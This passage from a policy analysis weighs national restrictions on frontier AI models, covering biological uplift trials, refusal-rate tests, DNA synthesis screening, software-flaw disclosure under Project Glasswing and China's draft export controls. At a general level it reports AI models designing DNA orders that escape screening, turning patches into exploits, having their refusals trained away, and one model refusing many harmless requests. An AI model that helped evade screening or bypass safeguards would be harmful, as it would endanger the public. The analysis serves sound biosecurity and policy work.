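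Trials without laboratory work give mixed but often larger effects. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review several in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, including one in which OpenAI found at most a slight, statistically insignificant gain from GPT-4 among 100 participants, and another in which RAND found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two trials with larger effects (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). One reported a 2.53-fold gain with Anthropic's Opus 4. In the other, 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with AI as without it.

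The study of 57 novices and the laboratory trial both included o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so weaker models can't explain the trial's smaller effect. The difference is more likely due to laboratory work itself and how novices use AI while doing it.

Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, describes a newer trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Twenty people without a science background had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten could use only Reflection's model Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score.

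Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't establish that because it had no group working without AI. The one high score also matters because biological risk depends more on rare successes than on average performance. Ten people are too few to tell whether one user in ten or one in a thousand would do as well.

Chan and colleagues think that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. States gain less in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter when they combine it with specialists and advanced facilities.

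Some researchers think the laboratory obstacle is weaker than the trial suggests. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that others overstate the need for hands-on experience and that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus.

Automation could also reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. Chan and colleagues describe AI agents that used a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran programs for robots and instruments, though people still worked at the bench. A lone attacker is unlikely to own such equipment, so for now these advances matter more for people who already work in a modern laboratory.

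### Developers' decisions in 2026

Developers have had to choose safeguards without waiting for better trials. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, summarise the main decisions up to the middle of the year:

- **Anthropic** applied stronger protections to Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. The company judged that the model fell short of its next threshold, which concerns help for experts and novel weapons.
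- **OpenAI** continued to treat its models, including GPT-5.5, as having "High" biological and chemical capability.
- **Google DeepMind** placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level but added safeguards as a precaution.

The companies made these decisions because they could not rule out that their models could help someone build a weapon, so the decisions are weak evidence that the models have done so. Ruling out this risk is also getting harder. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be "difficult or impossible" to show with current methods that a model has not reached the next threshold.

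Reflection used a different standard for Beam, rating its biological risk "Limited" because the model adds almost nothing to what other open-weight models offer. Judging marginal risk this way is reasonable for a single release but works badly if every developer does it. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so open models can become much more dangerous through small steps that each seem unimportant to the developer taking them. A threshold tied to a fixed ability, like Anthropic's, avoids this problem.

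*Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a medium-sized open model, left biology out of its weapons tests because making biological weapons takes specialised equipment. That reasoning applies to the attacker the report considers, someone working at home, but not to someone who already has access to a laboratory.

### What open-weight models know and refuse

Open-weight models have been close to closed ones on biological knowledge since at least 2025. Zhang cites an August 2025 OpenAI test in which the company's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.2 percentage points below its closed model o3 on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The leading DeepSeek and Moonshot models of the time did about as well.

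More recently, Reflection gave 13 open-weight models 100 questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The models all scored between 48% and 61%, while the median human expert scored below 31% on questions from their own field. Because the models' scores were so close, an attacker who lost access to one could get most of the same knowledge from another. Reflection didn't test leading closed models, so its results can't show how far ahead those models are now. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI focused on hacking, so it doesn't settle the question either.

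Models differ much more in what they refuse. Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio gave 52 models 398 risky biological requests and 144 harmless ones, repeating each request ten times.

| Model | Weights | Risky requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, July | Closed | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5, July | Closed | 52.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open | 47.1% |
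| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 | Open | Below 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% |

Strict models can also refuse harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of them, while most models answered more than 98%. Refusal rates for risky requests also vary widely among closed models. Google's older Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9–12%. Between May and July, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 28. A provider can strengthen or weaken a hosted model's safeguards after release, so a government that relies on them has to keep checking them.

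Some newer open-weight models refuse more often. When Reflection ran the same requests, Muse Glimmer refused 77%, Beam 65% and GPT-OSS-120B 61%. None of the other ten models refused more than 36%. GPT-OSS-120B had refused 47% in the earlier test, so the exact figures depend on how testers set up and grade the test.

One permissive model can make other models' refusals much less effective. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky requests, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive answer, even a wrong one, so an attacker would not necessarily get 379 useful answers. But a user can check one model's answers against another's.

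Users can also train these refusals away, though the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that for the largest models this risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. A novice is more likely to use a version that someone else has modified.

### What this implies for a ban

The laboratory trial and the refusal tests provide a rough check on the worked model's condition. Someone who loses access to every AI model still has the internet. If mid-2025 AI made success 1.4 times as likely, an attacker who lost it would keep about 70% of their previous chance of success. If the true figure was 2.6, the top of the plausible range, they would keep 38%. An attacker who still had an open-weight model might keep more.

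Suppose that nobody evades the ban and that the withheld model stops 95% of attempts, about the share of risky requests that Opus 4.8 refused.

- If the people it stops would have given up, a ban raises the number of successes 8 to 14 times, because all the attackers now use tools that stop nobody.
- If they would have carried on with other tools anyway, a ban reduces successes, but by less than 8%.

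A ban on a well-protected model could do great harm or a little good, depending on how easily attackers give up when safeguards stop them. The case for a ban is stronger if safeguards are weaker. Marshall and colleagues tested direct requests without jailbreaks, so a determined attacker would probably get past more than 5% of refusals. If the safeguards stopped only half of all attempts and every attacker they stopped kept trying, a ban would cut successes by 17% to 45%.

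The case also becomes stronger if a new model is much better than any other tool at laboratory guidance. If it made success ten times as likely as the alternatives did, a ban would cut successes by almost a third, even compared with a release whose safeguards stopped 95% of attempts. This again assumes that everyone the safeguards stopped carried on with other tools. This is the strongest biological argument for delay, but it depends on an advantage that no public laboratory trial has yet shown.

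These calculations use a typical task as a stand-in for a whole attack and leave out the chance of catching someone. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or almost 900 over the trial. A hosted provider has many chances to notice a novice who needs that much help, but loses them all if the novice moves to a downloaded model. An expert who needs only a few answers is much harder to spot.

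### Specialised biological tools

General-purpose models are only part of the biological risk. Scientists also use AI tools trained on biological data to predict how a protein will behave or to design new proteins and genes. These tools help develop vaccines and drugs, but some could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more harmful.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools, of which 61.5% were fully open source. According to Chan and colleagues, the study assessed 57 tools in detail, so about 13 had high misuse potential and eight of those were fully open. That is a small number, but anyone can copy an open tool. The study counted 1,107 tools across 76 countries and found no sign that developers restricted the more dangerous ones more tightly. A separate survey found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools.

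Researchers have used one of these tools to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. But according to Chan and colleagues, no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown in experiments that it works. Such a pathogen would need to combine several traits, including the ability to reproduce in people and spread between them.

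Leaving dangerous data out of training is only a partial safeguard for open tools. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training the model further.

A ban on a general-purpose model would leave these tools available but could make them harder to use, because such models can now operate specialised software for people who lack the training. Bengio and colleagues say that little research exists on how much this helps novices. The ban would no longer make the tools harder to use once an open-weight model could operate the same software.

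### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis is a more promising place to intervene, because that is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule. Screening customers and their orders lowers attackers' success rate whether they use closed or open models. It also works against attackers who are citizens, whom a ban on foreign users doesn't cover.

Screening software that compares DNA orders with known dangerous sequences may miss unfamiliar ones designed with AI. Reflection tested whether open-weight models could design orders that would escape screening software, and the best model, Kimi K3, scored 46% on average. Nobody ordered or made any DNA in that test, and commercial companies may use different software, so the score doesn't show how often a real order would succeed. It does suggest that screening companies need to update their methods as models improve. Laboratories can also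 increasingly make DNA on their own benchtop machines instead of ordering it, and screening doesn't stop a person who already has a dangerous pathogen.

Coverage is also uneven because a national screening rule binds only the sellers under that country's law. A customer turned away by one company can try another abroad, much as a refused user can try another model. If careful companies stop 90% of dangerous orders, but one attacker in five finds a seller that doesn't screen, the share stopped overall falls to 72%.

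Worldwide screening would be hard to achieve. Chan and colleagues report that international committees working on guidelines against the misuse of biotechnology have struggled with inadequate funding and weak enforcement. Still, closing a gap in screening is easier than undoing the release of a model, because a company that starts screening can check every later order. DNA also has to be shipped, so a country could require screening for imports as well as domestic sales. That would make an attack from inside the country harder, but it would not stop an outbreak that began in a country without screening.

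## What defenders lose when they are excluded

Critics of national restrictions expect a ban to hurt defenders more than attackers. Events in 2026 partly support this view. Organisations outside the United States waited weeks for models that American companies were already using to find flaws in software they both relied on. But a fix to shared software reaches users in every country, and by autumn the main shortage was of people to check, write and install fixes.

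### Why defenders might lose more

Defenders have to fix almost all of their flaws because an attacker needs only one that works. As a hypothetical example, suppose a network has 50 flaws and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding and using each one. The attacker gets in 92% of the time. If the defender fixes 40 of the flaws, the attacker still gets in 40% of the time. Defenders therefore gain most from a model when they can use it to search all their systems and can fix nearly every flaw it finds.

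The harm can also cross borders. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so they can use an unpatched server in an excluded country to attack the country that imposed the ban. In 2016, attackers used hijacked cameras and routers from around the world to make major American websites unreachable.

Patches can also help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested how well models can turn patches into working exploits. Working on its own from 18 recent Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built eight exploits that worked. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built eight that turned an ordinary user's access into full control. Epoch AI found with GLM-5.3 that attackers can now do some of this with an open model. When a small group uses a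 restricted model to fix hundreds of flaws, each published patch helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it.

However, that danger depends little on a company's nationality. Foreign companies can install the patch on the day it appears, and any company that delays is equally exposed. Excluding a foreign company from the model increases the danger only if the model would have helped it test and install patches sooner.

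### Who had to wait in 2026

European institutions spent about eight weeks without Mythos after Anthropic announced it in April. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks and public services use daily. No European institution could see the findings. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations at first. OpenAI offered a partial substitute in May, when it was reportedly in talks to give the European Commission access to a new model that could find software flaws (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

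Most American banks couldn't see the findings either, because researchers by convention keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out. Still, a central bank that knew which systems were affected could have watched them more closely.

The EU's cybersecurity agency was among the organisations admitted in June, but Anthropic received the directive ten days after announcing the expansion. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, access to Mythos 5 was restored on 30 June only for approved US government organisations and Glasswing participants. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported two days later that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models while criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry.

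The dispute continued at the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, though the official programme barely mentioned it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that if allies moved first, they could have every capability their adversaries have. Her argument assumes that allies can get the models, but Stanciuc notes that Washington was deciding which of them could.

Around the G7 summit three weeks earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and European diplomats had discussed a more predictable arrangement, a "trusted partner" scheme to give close allies special access, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report.

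The White House uses the same name for a programme that gives selected companies advanced models before the public gets them. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after but says outsiders know little about the programme. This uncertainty hurts even a company that eventually gets in, because until then it can't sensibly decide whether to train its staff on the model or pay for an alternative.

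British security teams faced a similar problem, although their government had better access than most. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* quotes several executives who now see that they depend on American models that a foreign government can switch off overnight. One executive, Chris Newton-Smith, says that few businesses had ever tested what would happen if they lost a model. These worries are reasonable, but the article gives no example of a British organisation that suffered an attack because it had lost access. The one business it names is the legal software company that sued over the directive.

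### What those with access found and fixed

Organisations with access to Mythos found flaws much faster than before. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and that several were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

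Mozilla's comparison is the most direct evidence of what a defender loses by having to use an older model, but Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust its figures without releasing the details.

Fixes came much more slowly, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models find there, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals for May.

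| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 flaws and maintainers fixed 532. At that pace, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years. Some won't need fixing, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check and expects some of those to be false alarms. But the company also has other confirmed flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

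Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slowest cases, and the true average is longer.

The security company VulnCheck is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes by November, 15 of them since September. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But VulnCheck had itself noted in September that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, about 200 more than VulnCheck counted in November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked both sets of figures and concluded that only part of VulnCheck's criticism is justified. He adds that the public totals leave out flaws that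 partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. According to Anthropic's May update, customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Defenders without Mythos could therefore still do a lot of useful work. Banning all of a provider's models would harm foreign defence far more than banning only the newest one.

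### The disclosures of October 2026

In October, the shortage of people to fix flaws became a public problem. PHP is a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let outsiders run their own code on a server.

A 2024 audit found one of two critical flaws in PHP, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Nobody knew how to exploit it then, and PHP's small security team couldn't agree on a fix that wouldn't break other software. A researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws on 11 August 2026, after AI-assisted work showed how serious they were. The PHP Foundation then made them its top security priority, but the patches didn't come out until 71 days later.

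News of the flaws leaked in the last two days. The foundation says Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit, and that Chainguard, which had received the fix early, released it before everyone else could get it. These leaks can't explain every attempted attack, because InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one four days before the patches. Several other security companies also saw attempts before the release (Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). These attempts may not have succeeded, and the foundation found no working exploit among those circulating the night before the release.

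Many website operators then struggled to install the fix. InfoQ reports that they spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

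GitLab, a platform on which companies store and build software, had similar trouble. Attackers began using one of its flaws a day after it was disclosed in September (Arghire, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*, 2026). That month the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave government agencies three days to patch a maximum-severity GitLab flaw (Fadilpašić, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*, 2026). In October GitLab patched two more flaws with the top severity score, and administrators who had updated on 12 October had to update again about ten days later (eSecurity Planet, *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update*, 2026).

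These cases suggest that exclusion from one leading model was not the main weakness in October. The official PHP patches came out for every country at once, and many owners still won't install them. Finding the flaws didn't require Mythos either. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that two teams found them independently with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. A better model can't patch a server that its owner has forgotten, but it could help an owner who doesn't know what software they run or who needs to adapt a patch to an unsupported version.

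More money and staff for maintainers would protect people in excluded countries as well as included ones. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the PHP Foundation wants companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security. Some AI programmes now provide staff as well as findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. In *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI likewise pairs its models with security engineers who check findings and help write patches.

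### Can a small group protect everyone?

The makers of widely used software can protect people who never get access to the model by fixing the flaws it finds. Several of these companies were founding partners of Glasswing (Anthropic (2026)). Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker pass off a fake banking website as the real one. The library's developers have fixed it, and the fix protects users equally in every country once their devices' software is updated. OpenAI's models have found flaws in the Chrome, Safari and Firefox browsers, and a 23-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system (The Hacker News (2026)).

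Admitting more defenders could slow this work. People who search the same code often find the same flaws, and VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates among Anthropic's findings alone. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Wider access also gives attackers more chances to gain use of the model. In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model.

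But a small group of software makers can protect only the software they make. A bank in Lisbon also runs programs its own staff wrote, and connects and configures its systems in its own way. No American partner will check that code or setup. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bank's systems have 100 serious flaws, 80 in shared software and 20 in its own code and settings. The makers fix half of the 80, and the bank installs half of those fixes.

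| What the bank does next | Flaws left |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 80 |
| Uses the model to fix half of its own 20 | 70 |
| Installs every available fix, without the model | 60 |
| Does both | 50 |

In this example, installing fixes promptly helps twice as much as having access to the model. If a bank already does this, the obvious next step is to improve its own code, which the model could help with.

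Excluded defenders can still use open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Cisco has released some that look for flaws in code. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate its own break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, so they probably won't yet match the newest closed ones.

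Attackers can use the same open models as defenders. A weaker model may be enough for an attacker, who needs only one flaw and can work from published patches, but not for a defender who has to search a whole network. The claim that exclusion weakens defence more than attack is therefore most convincing for an organisation's own systems and least convincing for shared software that others will fix anyway.

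### Biological defence

The 2026 disputes over allied access were about cyber defence, and the June directive probably did little to slow vaccine research or outbreak detection. Fable already passed flagged biology questions to Opus 4.8, as the Stimson Center notes, and that model stayed available. A vaccine researcher would have lost Fable's help only with questions that its safeguards didn't flag. Excluding foreign researchers from a vetted biology programme could do more harm, because the programme exists to give researchers help that the public version withholds.

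Software flaws can also weaken outbreak detection. Anthropic's published list includes a serious flaw in DHIS2, free software that health ministries in dozens of poorer countries use to record disease cases. Flaws of this type can let an attacker read or change a database. The ministries can benefit from a fix without access to Mythos, provided they have staff to install it.

### The comparison nobody has made

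No study appears to have compared attacks in countries that had access with attacks in countries that didn't. Anthropic's dashboard counts flaws by software project, so it doesn't show where the protected users are. A simple comparison of countries could also mislead, because many organisations with access are large, rich companies that would probably patch faster than average even without Mythos.

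A fairer test would be to admit similar organisations at different times and compare their break-in rates. Glasswing's June expansion by about 150 organisations might have allowed such a test if the directive hadn't interrupted the expansion. Even then, there would have been too few break-ins to measure the effect of access. If 5% of organisations suffered a serious break-in each year and access cut that to 4%, 150 members would average 6 break-ins a year instead of 7.5. Researchers would need about 6,700 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

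Patching speed would be easier to measure. Internet scans already show which version of PHP many servers run, and researchers could sort the results by country and by whether the server's owner had access to frontier AI. That would show whether access speeds up patching, but not how many attacks it prevents. To test the whole claim, researchers would also need to know how much the same restriction slows attackers, and there is even less data on that.

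## How other governments and developers respond

The case against restriction depends on people who lose access to one bloc's models being able to use the other's. They could not do so if China matched American limits. In October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry drafted export controls on frontier models, but the draft does not restrict hosted use and barely restricts open release. Moonshot published its strongest model less than three weeks later. So far, American restrictions on models have not led China to withhold its own, and there is little sign that they caused it to publish more.

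### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Chinese developers are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. Publishing model weights partly makes up for this shortage, because developers elsewhere improve the models at their own expense. Publishing them also lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products to a leading model.

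Companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that the company kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but that DeepSeek's release of the open model R1 changed the leadership's mind. They saw that an open model could make a company famous and still bring in some money from paid hosting. Li added that American customers won't use a Chinese company's API, so Zhipu has to publish its models to reach them.

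The Chinese state benefits from open models because its ministries, banks and armed forces can run them offline on classified data, and no foreign provider can cut off access. Zhang Huibin, a law professor, also sees a benefit abroad, arguing that countries that adopt free Chinese models will come to accept the technical standards that go with them.

American restrictions probably contributed to this policy, mainly through limits on chip exports. These limits worsen the chip shortage that makes open release attractive, so they may have given attackers more unprotected models as a side effect. The limits can't be the whole explanation, because companies facing the same shortage have chosen differently. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted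 to publish all weights and managers who cared more about API revenue. If more companies sided with the managers, the supply of open models would shrink even if no government acted.

The June directive to Anthropic is a less likely cause. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 five weeks after the directive, which is almost certainly too little time to plan and train a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters in response.

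### From tiered control to Announcement No. 48

Several Chinese legal scholars have argued in recent years for tiered control of open models. The stricter proposals described earlier would have kept some weights private. By July 2026 the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials there also suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

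On 16 October two ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The text from China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. An article for a Chinese news magazine, Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the thresholds for large models. Exporting a model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of these:

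- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

A model trained on data that the state classes as "important" would need a licence regardless of its size, and companies could not export a model trained on "core" data at all. Separate entries cover agents, such as those that can reliably break a task into 20 or more steps.

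The computing threshold is the same as in the American AI Diffusion rule, which also did not cover published weights. The ranking threshold is less suited to preventing misuse because it always covers ten models, however dangerous they are. Once newer models push one out of the top ten, a company could export it freely if it was also below the other two thresholds, even though the model would be as capable as before. The ministry also says it will remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced, which makes sense for a country protecting a lead. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who describe the aim as preventing an outflow of core technologies.

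Other entries address misuse directly: the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by the state broadcaster, CCTV News (央视新闻), a ministry spokesperson warned that non-state actors could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure. The spokesperson didn't mention biology when giving reasons for the AI entries. The draft would ban exports of some pathogen technology, but under a biomedical entry. A model that was dangerous only in biology might therefore need a licence only if it was very large, was highly ranked or had been trained on certain data.

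China's draft also seems to be more a response to the proposed sale of a company than to the directive against Anthropic. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. In December that year, Meta announced it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion, but China blocked the sale in April 2026. Rong treats the case as an important push towards the new controls. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, says officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026. The directive came on 12 June, so it could have influenced the later drafting, but no official has publicly linked the two.

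### What the draft lets through

The ministry looks at whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Someone abroad who sends questions to a model on a Chinese company's servers receives only answers, so the ministry doesn't count this as an export. BIS took much the same view of hosted software from 2009 until the directive.

| How a Chinese frontier model reaches a user abroad | Treatment under the draft |
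|---|---|
| API, app or website | Not an export |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Newly published weights | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the developer applies |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may apply |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs a licence |

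Nothing in the table stops a foreign attacker from using a restricted model. The attacker can use the hosted version, subject to the provider's safeguards, or wait for the developer to publish the weights.

The rules are strictest for private installations, in which one known customer receives a copy of the weights under a contract, while a developer that gives the same weights to everyone gets an automatic licence. This is backwards for preventing misuse, because a single customer is easier to vet than the whole world. It makes more sense if the aim is to control who owns and profits from Chinese technology, since a private sale can give one foreign company an advantage that open release does not.

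Rong's examples show how little the size and ranking thresholds affect open models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but their published versions are exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smaller but, Rong says, ranks in the top ten, and it is also exempt because it is published. The thresholds do affect Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters. Attackers already can't download ERNIE, so restricting exports of its weights does little to reduce the supply of substitutes.

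The ban on malicious-code technology could matter much more. If officials applied it to any general-purpose model able to write malware, Chinese developers could no longer publish their best coding models, but almost nothing would change if it covered only tools built to write malware. The ministry's promise of automatic licences for open release doesn't settle this, because a licence is no use for technology that companies are banned from exporting.

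The public could comment until 15 November. The bans and licence requirements take effect only with the final list. Until then, exporters must register and state the technology's recipient, destination, purpose and value. The announcement describes no approval step. According to Yuyuan Tantian, DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases and licences for use abroad within six days of the announcement.

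### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a test

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, a week after the draft came out. According to Phoenix (凤凰网), *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size threshold. That alone is enough for the draft to cover it, although it ranked 13th on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on users' real tasks, and so would miss the top ten on that measure. Kimi K3 was exempt because it was already public, but K3.1 Pro has new weights.

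Moonshot still released the weights on 5 November, Beijing time, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) also reports. It is unclear whether the company registered first, but DeepSeek's and MiniMax's experience suggests that registering would not have delayed it for long. The release came about 12 days after the announcement, compared with 11 for Kimi K3 in July, before any registration rule existed. Under the draft's final rules, Moonshot could expect an automatic licence unless officials applied the malicious-code ban to the model. The weights are now public technology, so they would also be exempt.

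Moonshot voluntarily removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot measured DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash at 85.7%, so an attacker could regain about half of what Moonshot had removed by using DeepSeek's model instead.

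This is still a useful precedent, because a leading open-weight developer accepted that some abilities shouldn't be in a public release and gave up some performance as a result. But one company's cuts can't protect people much while its competitors publish models without similar cuts. A shared rule could protect people more, and the ministry is in a position to write one. It could make the automatic licence for open release depend on a test of hacking and biological abilities, which would be close to what Huang Li and Chen Bing had proposed.

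### If both sides withheld weights

If China stopped its developers from publishing better models while the United States kept foreigners off the best American ones, excluded attackers could still download the existing open models but would fall further behind the frontier each month.

With its invented three-month doubling time and other assumptions unchanged, the worked model gives a rough idea of how this would change the effect of a ban. Suppose open models are five months behind when the last one is released.

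| Share of attempts that the withheld model's safeguards stop | Lag at which a ban starts to help | Wait after the last open release |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months | None |
| 90% | About 10 months | About 5 months |
| 99% | About 20 months | About 15 months |

If safeguards stop 90% of attempts, a ban would do harm for the first five months and then begin to help. The exact timing depends on the doubling time, but the pattern holds more generally. When China also holds back, the substitution argument weakens over time, but more slowly if the withheld American model is well protected.

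The argument might still hold for four reasons. The first is that further training can make published models more capable. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro on its Kimi website as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, so the large gain on the company's hacking test came from further training of a model that anyone could already download. Few outsiders have Moonshot's staff or computing power, but a state or another developer might.

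American companies such as OpenAI and Reflection also publish model weights, which the United States doesn't restrict either. A freeze that covered only China would still leave excluded users with new American open models, and they can remove those models' refusals too.

Hosted Chinese models would also remain available, and some attackers would switch to them. The providers would have records of that use, but the records would help only if the providers acted on them.

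Finally, governments would have to keep the freeze going for years, and a single leak could undo much of it. The incentive to break the freeze would also grow each month, because the next developer to publish would offer a bigger improvement over everything else available.

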